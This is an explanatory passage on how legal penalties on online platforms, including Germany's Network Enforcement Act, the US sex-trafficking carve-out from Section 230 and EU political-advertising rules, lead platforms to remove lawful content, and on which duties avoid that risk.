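The best-known test of penalties on platforms was Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which required large platforms to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Fines could reach €50 million. Critics predicted mass deletion, but in the first half of 2018 YouTube removed 27% of the items reported under the law, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%, far below the nearly 100% expected if platforms had deleted everything to be safe.

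These figures are inconclusive, because platforms checked complaints against their own rules first and may have made those rules stricter in response to the law. Facebook's total was only 1,704 items, and the German authorities later fined it €2 million for reporting complaints incompletely. The authorities penalised procedural failures rather than individual wrong decisions about posts, which gave platforms less reason to remove posts out of caution.

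A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank, is more worrying. Its researchers collected comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Legal experts found that between 87.5% and 99.7% were lawful, with the highest shares in Germany. But the study is much weaker evidence of how many deletions fines caused, because page owners and users also delete comments, and platforms ban spam and insults even in countries without such a law.

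The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied the German law and found that posts about refugees became less hateful and that attacks on refugees fell more in places with more far-right Facebook users. So the law changed what people posted or saw, even though the authorities imposed few fines.

A US law on sex trafficking provides evidence of over-removal. When Congress removed Section 230's protection for sex trafficking in 2018, the classified-ads site Craigslist closed its entire personals section. By 2021 federal prosecutors had used the new offence created by the law once. Severity alone was enough to make a cautious company drop a lawful service, even though the chance of prosecution was almost zero.

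The other case, the EU's rules on political advertising, concerns elections directly. The rules took full effect in October 2025. They require detailed labels, ban foreign sponsors in the three months before a vote and allow fines of up to 6% of turnover. Google and Meta responded by ending political ads in the EU, though no official had ordered either company to remove a lawful ad. This closed a channel that Doppelganger had used, but that small parties and new candidates had also relied on to reach voters cheaply.

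The Digital Services Act offers some protection against this. Platforms must give users reasons for a removal, handle their appeals and take part in independent dispute settlement, and careless deletion can itself be a violation. These rules work like a small W. They protect people whose posts a platform deletes, but not a candidate when a platform stops selling political ads.

Duties that don't require a platform to judge content are the safest. A platform can verify who bought an ad, keep the payment record and give it to investigators on a judge's order, without deciding whether the ad is true. Requiring this would make domestic accomplices easier to find but would do little about unpaid posts from throwaway accounts. Extending identity checks to all users would expose dissidents and whistleblowers as well as Storm-1516's hired witnesses.
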